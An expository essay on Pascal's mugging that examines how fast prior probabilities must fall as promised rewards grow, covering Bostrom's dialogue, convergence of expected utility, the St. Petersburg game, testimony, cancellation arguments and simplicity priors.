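# Assigning prior probabilities to hypotheses that promise unlimited rewards

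## The mugger's offer and the two questions it raises

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when the outcomes of one's acts are uncertain. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our supposedly simulated world to run a program that "simulates and kills" 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for a number far too large to write out. In a later version, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) had the stranger promise instead to save that many simulated people from death and give them long and happy lives in return for five dollars. The stranger offers no evidence beyond his word. Nearly everyone would keep the money, yet a standard way of weighing outcomes by their probabilities seems to require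 handing it over.

A possible world is a complete way things might be. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* gives the example of a world that differs from ours in that he has crossed his legs the other way. A hypothesis is a set of possible worlds, so the stranger's claim is the set of all worlds in which he has the powers he describes and will use them as he says. An agent's credence in a hypothesis is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. Her prior is her credence before she takes the evidence at hand into account.

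Evidence then changes the prior through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin tossed twenty times. Before the tosses, your credence in any exact sequence of heads and tails should be 1 in 1,048,576. Afterwards, you read your record of the tosses and are nearly certain of one sequence, because that record is more than a million times likelier if that sequence came up than if it did not. A very low prior is therefore no great obstacle to belief when strong evidence is easy to get. The stranger's bare assertion is much weaker evidence than a record of coin tosses, since anyone can easily say such things, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior.

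The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes (their values to the agent), each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* uses the example of a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values each dollar at one unit of utility, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and declining has an expected utility of 0, so she should bet.

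Now apply the same sum to the stranger. Let *N* be the number of people he threatens, *v* the disutility of one death and *c* the value of five dollars. Let *p* be the amount by which paying lowers the probability that he kills them. (It has to be a difference, since he might kill them anyway, or might be provoked by payment.) Paying has the higher expected utility whenever

*p* × *N* × *v* > *c*.

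Some *N* satisfies this however small *p* is. The argument assumes that utility is unbounded, meaning that for any outcome, there is another that is better by any amount you choose. If utility had an upper limit, a small enough *p* would justify keeping the money.

It remains to say how large 3↑↑↑↑3 is. In the notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, a single arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

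- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this probability gives a number that is, for all practical purposes, still 3↑↑↑↑3. Even 3↑↑4, a much smaller number equal to a tower of four threes, has more than 3.6 trillion digits, and the same multiplication would remove only a few million of them.

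Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars because of this argument. He worried that a machine built to follow the calculation would have no instinct to stop it from paying, and he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain where the calculation goes wrong.

### Bostrom's version

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) introduced the case to the philosophy journals. In this short dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun proposes a deal instead. He offers to return the next day with double the contents of Pascal's wallet, then raises the offer to ten times the contents. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal has a good reason to refuse this too, because he thinks a man like this is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

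The mugger then changes his approach and claims to have magical powers that let him deliver any finite amount of utility. He asks Pascal for the probability that he both has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this answer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which they agree to call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 Utils, minus the 1 Util the wallet is worth. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

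Pascal's mistake may seem to be that he named his odds before he heard the reward. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply in the same issue of *Analysis*, describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play it if they had to go first. In a second game, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the condition is met whenever *m* exceeds *n*. Pascal was in the first player's position, so the mugger could win by naming a large enough reward.

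Pascal is still in trouble if he refuses to give odds until he has heard the reward. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who does this. The mugger agrees, but asks him for a rule that gives a probability for each number of days he might promise. If Pascal has any positive credence that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises, then before he hears the promise, his credence that the mugger would deliver *x* days is at least that high for every *x*, and a large enough *x* outweighs the low probability. Pascal can reply that an enormous promise is itself evidence of fraud, and the mugger grants that he may lower his credence on hearing one. But this protects Pascal against every possible promise only if his credence falls at least about as fast as the promises grow, and ordinary suspicion of large promises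 does not obviously lower it that fast.

Yudkowsky was unhappy with Bostrom's numbers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he said he would readily give a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person's having such powers, which would make a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days worth less than one day. His original problem concerned a simplicity prior, under which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest program that describes it. In the usual form, each additional bit halves the probability, so sixty bits are enough to bring it below 10⁻¹⁸, and a full description of a being who runs our world could easily need more. But a very short program can specify a googolplex, which is 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰, while a penalty to match that number would take something like 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Promised rewards can therefore grow much faster than the penalty, and expected utilities under such priors may fail to converge.

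The complaint is fair about the figure Pascal gives, but changing the figure would not fix the problem in Bostrom's story. The mugger can promise any finite amount, so if Pascal had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger would have promised more days. The probability stays too high in Bostrom's case because Pascal has committed himself to a figure. Yudkowsky's agent has instead committed herself to a general method for setting priors, and it does not lower the probability fast enough as the promised reward grows, which makes her problem harder to dismiss as a bargaining mistake.

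Yudkowsky also regretted that people began to apply the name to any charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the chance of success was small. He says the original difficulty does not arise for stakes on the scale of the visible universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

Both versions borrow their name from Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for wagering that God exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* reconstructs it, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. With a positive credence *p* in God's existence, the expected utility of wagering is

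∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞,

where *f*₁ is the finite value of having wagered when there is no God. The expected utility of not wagering is finite, so one should wager, however small *p* may be.

Many of the standard objections to Pascal's Wager depend on its infinite reward. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright, and so does any other plan with some positive chance of ending in a wager. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer wagering outright to these other plans. In Bostrom's case, the reward is finite. If Pascal tosses a coin and pays only on heads, his expected gain falls from 99 Utils to 49.5, so paying outright is clearly better.

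Rival gods cause similar trouble for the wager. A deity might admit only atheists to heaven, and if all the expected utilities are infinite, it is easy, as Yudkowsky says, to argue that they cancel. The mugger's offer involves finite quantities, which cancel only when they match exactly. If paying is even slightly more likely to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people than to kill them, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is large enough to favor paying.

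So the mugging needs unbounded utility, but not an infinite reward. The classical axioms of expected utility theory rule out infinite utilities because one of them requires that small changes in probability make only small changes in value. Hájek and Jackson note that this axiom is consistent with unbounded utilities. They also observe that Pascal could have promised a finite heaven instead. He has finitely many readers, so among those who give God a positive probability, some reader gives the lowest, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that reader. When Bostrom's Pascal tries to escape by confessing doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

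### Two questions about the stranger's claim

Hájek and Jackson show that the problem lies in the credences the agent already has, not just in the reliability of promises, because it arises even when no one has promised anything. There is some chance that a random person in a stadium crowd, who has never spoken to you, would repay the gift of your wallet with an immense reward. If the chance and the reward are large enough, you should hand it over. But there is also some chance that this person would respond with many days of misery, and if every such story has a positive probability, it is hard to see what the expected value of the gift would be.

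This raises the question of which prior over such hypotheses is justified. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal finds a formula that lets him refuse, but needs a steeper one when the mugger improves the offer. The mugger asks what, apart from the wish to refuse, would motivate one formula over the other, and Pascal admits he has no clear idea. A prior that blocks the mugging is not hard to write down, but it is much harder to justify to someone who did not already want to refuse.

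A more radical question is whether the mere possibility of the stranger's claim justifies giving it any probability. The argument for paying begins when Pascal concedes that the claim is possible and agrees to put a number on it, but he could have questioned the second step. The same doubt applies to Pascal's wager, in which the historical Pascal wrote that "reason can decide nothing here". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to suggest that someone with no evidence either way who names any probability, even one half, is pretending to have evidence that she lacks.

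Having no credence in a claim differs from having a credence of zero, and both differ from having a tiny credence. Suppose the mugger makes Bostrom's final offer of 10¹⁸ happy days. Ann's credence that he will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, Ben's is zero, and Cara has none. Each of them faces three situations. In the first, the mugger wants the wallet, which is worth 1 Util, in exchange. In the second, he makes the same offer for nothing. In the third, he correctly calls twenty tosses of a fair coin, which he would certainly do if his claim were true but could do only by luck if it were false.

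| | The offer costs 1 Util | The offer is free | Credence after the twenty calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (10⁻¹⁶) | Pays: expected gain of 99 Utils | Accepts: expected gain of 100 Utils | About 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ben (zero) | Refuses: expected loss of 1 Util | Indifferent: expected gain of 0 | Still zero |
| Cara (none) | No expected utility to compare | Accepts, without using a probability | Still none |

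Ben's probability stays at zero after the coin tosses because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio, however large, gives zero. Cara has no prior probability to multiply, so she cannot use the tosses to calculate a new one.

She can still accept the free offer, because she has nothing to lose by it and would gain if the mugger were honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of reasoning with a magician's coin about which you know nothing at all. A correct bet wins $1, and you get an extra $1 for betting on heads whatever happens. Heads then pays $2 or $1 and tails pays $0 or $1, so you should bet on heads without any view about the coin. (Ben could accept the free offer on similar grounds if he regards the mugger's claim as possible despite his zero, but his expected utilities leave him indifferent.)

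This reasoning fails when the offer costs something. Cara does worse by paying if the mugger is lying and vastly better if he is not, and she cannot use expected utility to weigh these outcomes. Her lack of a credence prevents the mugger's calculation, but it does not by itself give her a reason to keep the wallet.

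## How quickly probability must fall as the promised reward grows

Suppose that an agent, unlike Cara, has a credence for every reward the stranger might deliver. Number the possible outcomes of paying 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Let *p*(*n*) be her credence in outcome *n*, and let *U*(*n*) be its utility. The expected utility of paying is then the infinite sum

*p*(1)*U*(1) + *p*(2)*U*(2) + *p*(3)*U*(3) + …

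She can compare this with the value of her five dollars only if the sum converges, meaning the running total approaches a finite value as she adds more terms.

When some outcomes are good and others bad, she needs the sum to converge absolutely, which means that the total of *p*(*n*) × |*U*(*n*)|, which counts every loss as a gain, must be finite. A gamble called the Pasadena game shows why. Outcome *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ, and its utility is 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is even. Taken in order, the terms are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 0.69. If you instead take two gains before each loss, the same terms become 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 1.04. The outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both sums, and possible worlds come in no particular order, so she has no reason to prefer either figure as the expected utility.

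### Which combinations converge

Suppose outcome *n* is a gift of *n* happy days, *U*(*n*) = *n*, and an agent's prior is proportional to 1/*n*². This is a proper probability distribution, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, and dividing each term by that total makes the credences add up to 1. The agent then has a credence of about 61 percent in a gift of one day and about 1 in 16,000 in a gift of exactly a hundred days. Her expected number of days is still infinite, because multiplying 1/*n*² by *n* leaves 1/*n*, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. That sum grows so slowly that the problem is easy to miss. Gifts of up to 7.8 million days together contribute only 10 days to the expectation, and the total reaches 20 only when gifts of up to about 110 trillion days are included.

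A prior proportional to 1/*n*³ falls fast enough to keep the expected number of days finite. Multiplying by *n* leaves 1/*n*², whose sum over all positive integers converges. The expected number of days is that sum divided by the sum of 1/*n*³, which is 1.645/1.202, or about 1.37.

But convergence depends on the utility function as well as the prior. If outcome *n* is worth 2ⁿ days, the terms are proportional to 2ⁿ/*n*³. They shrink to 0.25 at *n* = 4, climb back above 1 at *n* = 10 and pass 39,000 at *n* = 30, so the sum diverges. With a prior proportional to 1/4ⁿ, the sum would converge for these rewards too.

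| Prior proportional to | Expected utility if *U*(*n*) = *n* | Expected utility if *U*(*n*) = 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*n*² | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1/*n*³ | 1.37 | Infinite |
| 1/4ⁿ | 1.33 | 3 |

No prior that spreads its probability over infinitely many outcomes is steep enough for every utility function. Given any such prior, set *U*(*n*) = 1/*p*(*n*) wherever *p*(*n*) is above zero. Each of these terms is *p*(*n*) × 1/*p*(*n*) = 1, and infinitely many ones add up to infinity. (This utility function has to be unbounded, since infinitely many positive credences can add up to 1 only if some are as small as you like.)

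In the other direction, every utility function on such a list has some prior that makes its expected utility finite. Given *U*, set

*p*(*n*) = *C* / (2ⁿ × (1 + |*U*(*n*)|)),

where *C* is the constant that makes the credences add up to 1. Then *p*(*n*) × |*U*(*n*)| is always less than *C*/2ⁿ, so the absolute values add up to less than *C*. Every outcome on the list keeps a positive probability.

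This method starts from the utility function, which is an odd basis for judging what a stranger can do. Two people with the same evidence might need different priors because they value happy days differently. If the prior is chosen on other grounds, expected utility may not converge. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that, for priors built on algorithmic probability, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

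### The St. Petersburg game

The best-known divergent sum in decision theory comes from a coin game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player wins $2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flips. The probability of needing exactly *n* flips is 1/2ⁿ, so every term in the expected winnings is $1 and the sum is infinite. Each prize is the reciprocal of its probability, as in the construction *U* = 1/*p*. By this calculation, a player should pay any entrance fee, even though she has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning more than $100.

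Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed that the value of money grows only as the logarithm of the amount. The game is then worth the same as a guaranteed $4, even though the logarithm has no upper limit. But if the prizes are 2^(2ⁿ) dollars, their logarithms double with each flip and the sum diverges again.

Another reply, which Hiller and Hasan cite from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. If the house can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about 1.1 trillion, and pays that for any longer run of tails, the game is worth only $41. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal's mugging is a deeper problem because the mugger needs no bank. He only needs Pascal to accept some chance that he will keep his promise, and he can make his offer anywhere and at any time.

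The difference is smaller than they suggest. A gambler might also have some tiny credence that the casino's bank really has no limit, and a tiny fraction of an infinite expectation is still infinite. Jeffrey's reply therefore works only for someone who gives no credence to an unlimited bank and whose credence in ever larger banks falls fast enough. (It need not fall very fast, because doubling the bank adds only a dollar to the value of the game.)

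A more important difference is that the coin fixes the probabilities in the St. Petersburg game. A player who trusts the coin cannot decide that forty tails in a row are less likely than 1 in 2⁴⁰. Pascal's credences about the mugger are his own, so he has more room to make them fall faster as the prize grows. But suppose he has a positive credence that the mugger will take the wallet and then play a St. Petersburg game with prizes in happy days. If that hypothesis is true, paying has an infinite expectation, which stays infinite when multiplied by any positive credence. Pascal can give every particular prize a positive probability, but to keep the total expectation finite, he must give zero probability to the hypothesis that such a game determines the prize.

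### Baumann's reply to Bostrom

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres do not apply to promises of magic. Baumann replies in *Counting on numbers* that the probability of delivery should fall as the promise grows. The writer Gwern Branwen says in the essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that Baumann gives little argument for this beyond calling it "extremely implausible" that the probability is independent of the promise.

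Branwen tries to supply a better one. The mugger could promise infinitely many amounts, and if Pascal's credence that he will pay each of them never drops below some positive minimum, the credences add up to infinity. That is impossible for claims such as "he will pay exactly 1 day" and "he will pay exactly 2 days", because at most one of them can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But Bostrom's mugger claims that, for every amount, he will deliver it if he promises it. All of these conditional claims can be true together, so the probability calculus alone does not make Pascal's credence fall as the amount grows. He can give each claim a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁶ without contradicting himself.

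*Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post of 2010 on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to Baumann on similar grounds. The mugger would use the same magic to produce any amount, so the post's author thinks that Pascal's credence should depend on whether the magic exists, whatever the size of the promise. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver *x* days can be split into two parts:

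P(magic) × P(delivers *x*, given magic) + P(no magic) × P(delivers *x*, given no magic).

For a large promise, the second part is practically zero. Bostrom's Pascal gives the magic a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and, if it exists, gives the mugger a one-in-ten chance of keeping any promise. The first part is therefore 10⁻¹⁶ whatever *x* is.

A commenter on the post replied that no single probability can be right for every promise. Suppose you put the probability that the mugger will keep any promise at 10⁻³⁰, and he then promises an easy card trick. You would expect him to succeed about 80 percent of the time. The commenter is right, but the example shows only that small promises are easier to keep. In the formula, the card trick raises the second part. Raising it does not lower the first part when the promise is large.

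To defend Baumann, Pascal has to look inside the hypothesis of magic. Perhaps there are many hypotheses, according to which the mugger's powers give out at a thousand days, a million days and so on, and the credence that they reach *x* days falls toward zero as *x* grows. The credence that they have no limit must then be zero, unless Pascal thinks that a being with unlimited powers would become less and less willing to keep its promises as they grew. We know something about how wealth is distributed among people, which is why the doubt about 20,000 livres was reasonable. We know nothing comparable about the distribution of magical powers, so any particular rate at which Pascal's credence falls needs a defense of its own. (A penalty proportional to the number of people affected would supply a rate, if something justified the penalty.)

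### Three rates of fall

Branwen compares three cases. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can always find a promise large enough for Pascal to accept. If the probability falls in exact proportion to the reward's growth, every promise has the same expected value, so Pascal accepts all of them or none. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, larger promises have lower expected values, so once a promise is too large for Pascal to accept, he rejects every larger one too.

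In a variation that another commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* called Pascal's Reformed Mugger, the mugger wants nothing in return and offers, once only, whatever amount of utility you ask for. How much you should ask for depends on how fast your credence in receiving *x* falls as *x* grows. If it falls as 1/√*x*, you should always ask for more, so there is no best request. If it falls as 1/*x*, all requests are equally good. If it falls as 1/*x*², you should ask for as little as possible.

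Branwen prefers that the probability fall in exact proportion to the growth of the reward. Suppose that it falls faster, and that a mugger, instead of asking for $20, asks for a penny, makes a correspondingly smaller promise, and says that he will ask another 1,999 times. Pascal might accept all 2,000 small deals but refuse the single large one, although the same total changes hands. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* treats this as an inconsistency, but it is hard to see why. Someone who can deliver a thousand days on each of 2,000 occasions has shown nothing about whether he can deliver two million days at once, just as people who repay small loans may default on large ones.

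Even if probability falls in exact proportion to the promised reward, the expected reward can be infinite. Suppose that Pascal's credence that paying would bring him at least *x* days is *k*/*x* for some small constant *k*. Any particular promise of *x* days is then worth only *k* days, so he can refuse it. But the expected number of days from paying equals the sum, over every *x*, of the probability of getting at least *x* days. That sum is *k* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. So although Pascal can refuse any promise of a specific number of days, he still cannot work out the expected utility of handing his wallet to someone who hasn't specified a number.

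The dialogue by Hiller and Hasan turns on this gap. Their Pascal says that if the mugger promises *x* days of bliss, the probability that he will deliver is

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

Every promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day. To value the deal before hearing the promise, Pascal also needs a credence for each promise the mugger might make. He chooses 1/2ˣ for a promise of *x* days, which makes the whole deal worth roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ other people to silently promise *x* days whenever the mugger does. This multiplies each term in the sum by 2ˣ and cancels the 1/2ˣ. The terms now rise toward one millionth instead of shrinking, and infinitely many of them add up to infinity. Pascal thinks the story about the Boss has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 10¹⁸ leaves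 it infinite. The steeper formula that he could not justify, which replaces *x* with 2ˣ, brings the total down to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of a day even if the Boss is real.

Pascal might hope to make up for a poor choice of rate by being modest about his estimates, since nobody can reliably tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁹. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, works out what such modesty requires. In his simplest model, half of all muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest, half have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a reward that, by that estimate, is worth 1.5 times his wallet. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 of the wallet, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer a reward ten thousand times larger. That offer is really worth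 more than 7,500 wallets, so Pascal should plan to pay, even though this mugger looks less trustworthy.

Russell then assumes that Pascal has some skill at estimating probabilities. His estimation errors now follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and he expects the true probabilities to center on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. This correction lets him resist a mugger who offers a hundredfold return, but not one who offers a thousandfold. Wider errors call for a larger correction, but the correction is always finite, so a large enough offer always overcomes it.

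### What the stranger's word is worth

The mugger's promise states the size of the reward, but it is also testimony. People without any powers can make the same promise, so by Bayes' theorem, its effect on Pascal's credence depends on how much more likely a genuine benefactor is to make it than a liar is.

*Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, another LessWrong post, uses Bayes' theorem to limit how persuasive a stranger's request for money can be. Suppose you have some prior credence that giving the stranger $1,000 will save exactly *N* beings. When he asks for the money and says that it will save *N* beings, your credence rises by a factor of at most 1 divided by the probability that he would ask. At a philosophy conference, where people make such requests for fun, that factor might be less than 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick, the factor would be at most a few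 billion. The same bound holds for any evidence with a positive prior probability, so such evidence can make a finite expected utility much larger but never infinite.

The post adds that *f* should decrease as *N* grows. In that case, *f*(*N*) is at most 1/*N*, because the first *N* credences are each at least *f*(*N*) and sum to at most 1. The prior expectation from any exact number is then at most one life. But this argument does not bound the expectation if the stranger says that he will save *at least* *N* beings. The author expects any reasonable *f* to handle such claims, but a prior proportional to 1/*N*² decreases steadily and still gives them an infinite expectation. The author also concedes that *f* would not decrease steadily under a simplicity prior, which favors round numbers that a short program can specify.

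Two centuries earlier, Pierre-Simon Laplace had studied how a liar's choice of number affects belief. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, he considers an urn of numbered tickets and a witness who announces which one came out. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 tickets, and the witness, who tells the truth nine times in ten, announces number 79. The prior probability of 79 was 1 in 1,000, but if another ticket came out, a liar with no favorite number had only 1 chance in 999 of choosing 79. The two small numbers cancel, so the probability that 79 came out is 9/10, however many tickets the urn holds.

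If the witness has something to gain from announcing 79, and so picks it one time in nine when he lies, the probability that 79 was drawn falls to 9/120, or 7.5 percent, as Laplace calculates in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In a related example, a ball is drawn from an urn containing one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness says it was white. If the ball was black, his only possible lie is "white". If he is as honest as before, the probability that the ball was white is only about 1 in 112 given his report, and it falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of black balls.

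Commenters on *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* disagreed about whether the mugger's promise is more like number 79 or the white ball. One pointed out that if the stranger names a random-looking number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, the prior for exactly that number is tiny, but so is the chance that a liar would choose it, and the likelihood ratio makes up for the low prior. Another replied that people who make numbers up tend to choose round ones, whereas the true number of beings in some universe would probably look random. If so, a promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 is suspicious partly because the number is so easy to say.

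This helps against popular numbers, but the habits of liars can't make up for a prior that falls too slowly. Let *h*(*x*) be Pascal's credence that the mugger will promise exactly *x* days and would keep the promise. Suppose Pascal should refuse every promise above some size. Then for each of these promises, *x* × *h*(*x*) is at most the price of the wallet times the probability that the mugger makes that promise. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the sum of *x* × *h*(*x*) over the large promises is at most the price of the wallet. If that sum diverges, Pascal should accept some promises above any given size, however liars choose their numbers.

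For example, suppose *h*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*² and sums to 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose also that liars choose a number of *k* digits with probability 1/2ᵏ and then pick the digits at random. If the wallet is worth one day, Pascal should refuse promises of short numbers and accept every promise of a number with 51 or more digits, because liars rarely produce any particular number of that length.

Hiller and Hasan focus on the mugger's request for money rather than the size of the promised reward. A being with vast powers would have little need for Pascal's money, while an ordinary swindler would want it. They conclude that the request is evidence *against* the powers, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are wrong to treat the mugger's word as slightly favorable evidence. The economist Robin Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* separates two reasons for doubting a claim about a large disaster: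 people exaggerate to get attention, and larger disasters are rarer. Hiller and Hasan's argument, like Hanson's first reason, concerns the speaker's motives. It makes every large promise less credible, but unless the suspicion keeps growing with the promise, it lowers Pascal's credence by a fixed factor, which the mugger can offset by promising more.

### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

Hiller and Hasan's own solution considers what might happen if Pascal refuses to pay, and does not rely on a steep prior. They keep unbounded utility and do not ignore probabilities merely because they are small. In their dialogue, a mysterious stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might later give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused. The mugger protests that this is outlandish, but his own offer was outlandish too, and he mentioned only the remote rewards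 of paying. According to Hiller and Hasan, each remote outcome of paying is matched by a remote outcome of refusing with the same probability and value, so Pascal can leave both out and keep his wallet.

They do not apply this to every small risk. Pascal might worry that the mugger will knock him out. He could divide that danger into a quadrillion instants, each with a negligible probability. Stepping back lowers the probability at every instant and creates no matching set of dangers, so he should step back. Similarly, they say, driving a car is slightly more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, and the small probability of harm counts.

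Yudkowsky had already objected in the original *Pascal's Mugging* that finite stakes cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Suppose that paying and refusing each have about a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of bringing 10¹⁸ happy days, and that the wallet is worth one happy day. The two probabilities must agree to within 1 percent, or the difference will outweigh the wallet. If the reward is 10³⁰ days, they must agree to within one part in 100 trillion. For 3↑↑↑↑3 days, they must in practice be equal.

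Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that computes the complexity of each hypothesis. For such a machine, it would seem an astonishing coincidence if two independently calculated probabilities agreed that closely. Hiller and Hasan have a different kind of agent in mind. They allow that some of these possibilities may be objectively likelier than others, but say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set than from the other. If he is unsure which side is favored, and his uncertainty is the same in both directions, the expected difference is exactly zero. This requires no coincidence, just as none is required to give equal credence to heads and tails for a coin that may be biased either way.

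Very little evidence is enough to upset the balance. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader observed that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might also cause immense suffering outside our simulation, yet nobody avoids typing them. Another answered that the mugger's case is different because he has *said* what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict, whereas nobody has said anything about QWERTYUIOP. Hiller and Hasan can reply that a genuine wizard would not be begging for wallets. That lowers the credence that the mugger is a wizard, but it does not show that a wizard who promised to reward payment would be just as likely to reward refusal. If the mugger's word makes a reward for paying even slightly more likely than a reward for refusing, Pascal should pay if the promised reward is large enough. The mysterious stranger admits that perhaps he should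 if the two sides are unequal.

If the evidence happened to favor refusal, Pascal would keep his wallet, but the remote rewards would still determine his choice. A mugger who learned of this could promise the reward for refusing and threaten some terrible harm for paying, or try anything else that might get Pascal to pay.

Cancellation also depends on the convergence that it was supposed to make unnecessary. When there are infinitely many possibilities, Hiller and Hasan ask for a one-to-one matching between the two sides. Suppose the remote possibilities of paying contribute 1 + 1 + 1 + … to its expected utility, and those of refusing contribute the same. If we match the first possibility of paying with the first of refusing, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If we instead match the second possibility of paying with the first of refusing, the third with the second,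 and so on, the first possibility of paying is left unmatched, and paying comes out ahead by 1. Shifting the match by a million places puts paying ahead by a million. If both sums converge absolutely, every matching gives the same difference, but then Pascal's prior already falls fast enough.

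## Priors that favour simple hypotheses

Pascal would not have to choose for himself how fast his priors fall if a general rule set the prior of every hypothesis. The best-developed such rule is the simplicity prior used in Yudkowsky's original problem, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Theorems show that it predicts very well, but expected utilities computed from it diverge for a very wide class of unbounded utility functions.

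### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print it. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, since hardly any such records can be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

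Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, defines the Solomonoff prior by imagining a universal computer whose program comes from tossing a fair coin once for each bit. The prior probability of a string *x* is the probability that the computer's output begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

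where ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A program of 20 bits contributes 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, because that is the chance of tossing it. The shortest programs make up most of the sum, so the prior of *x* is roughly 2 to the minus its Kolmogorov complexity. The same recipe works for whole hypotheses. Each gets a weight of about 2 to the minus its own complexity, and the prior's prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

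The main argument for this prior is a theorem of Solomonoff's about prediction. Suppose that some computable process of complexity *K* generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The expected squared errors of the prior's predictions, added up over the whole sequence, come to at most about 0.35 × *K* plus a constant. For a process of 1,000 bits, that is about 350 plus the constant for infinitely many predictions, so the errors must shrink toward zero. The agent does not have to know which process it is. (Whether such results justify a preference for simplicity is a further question.)

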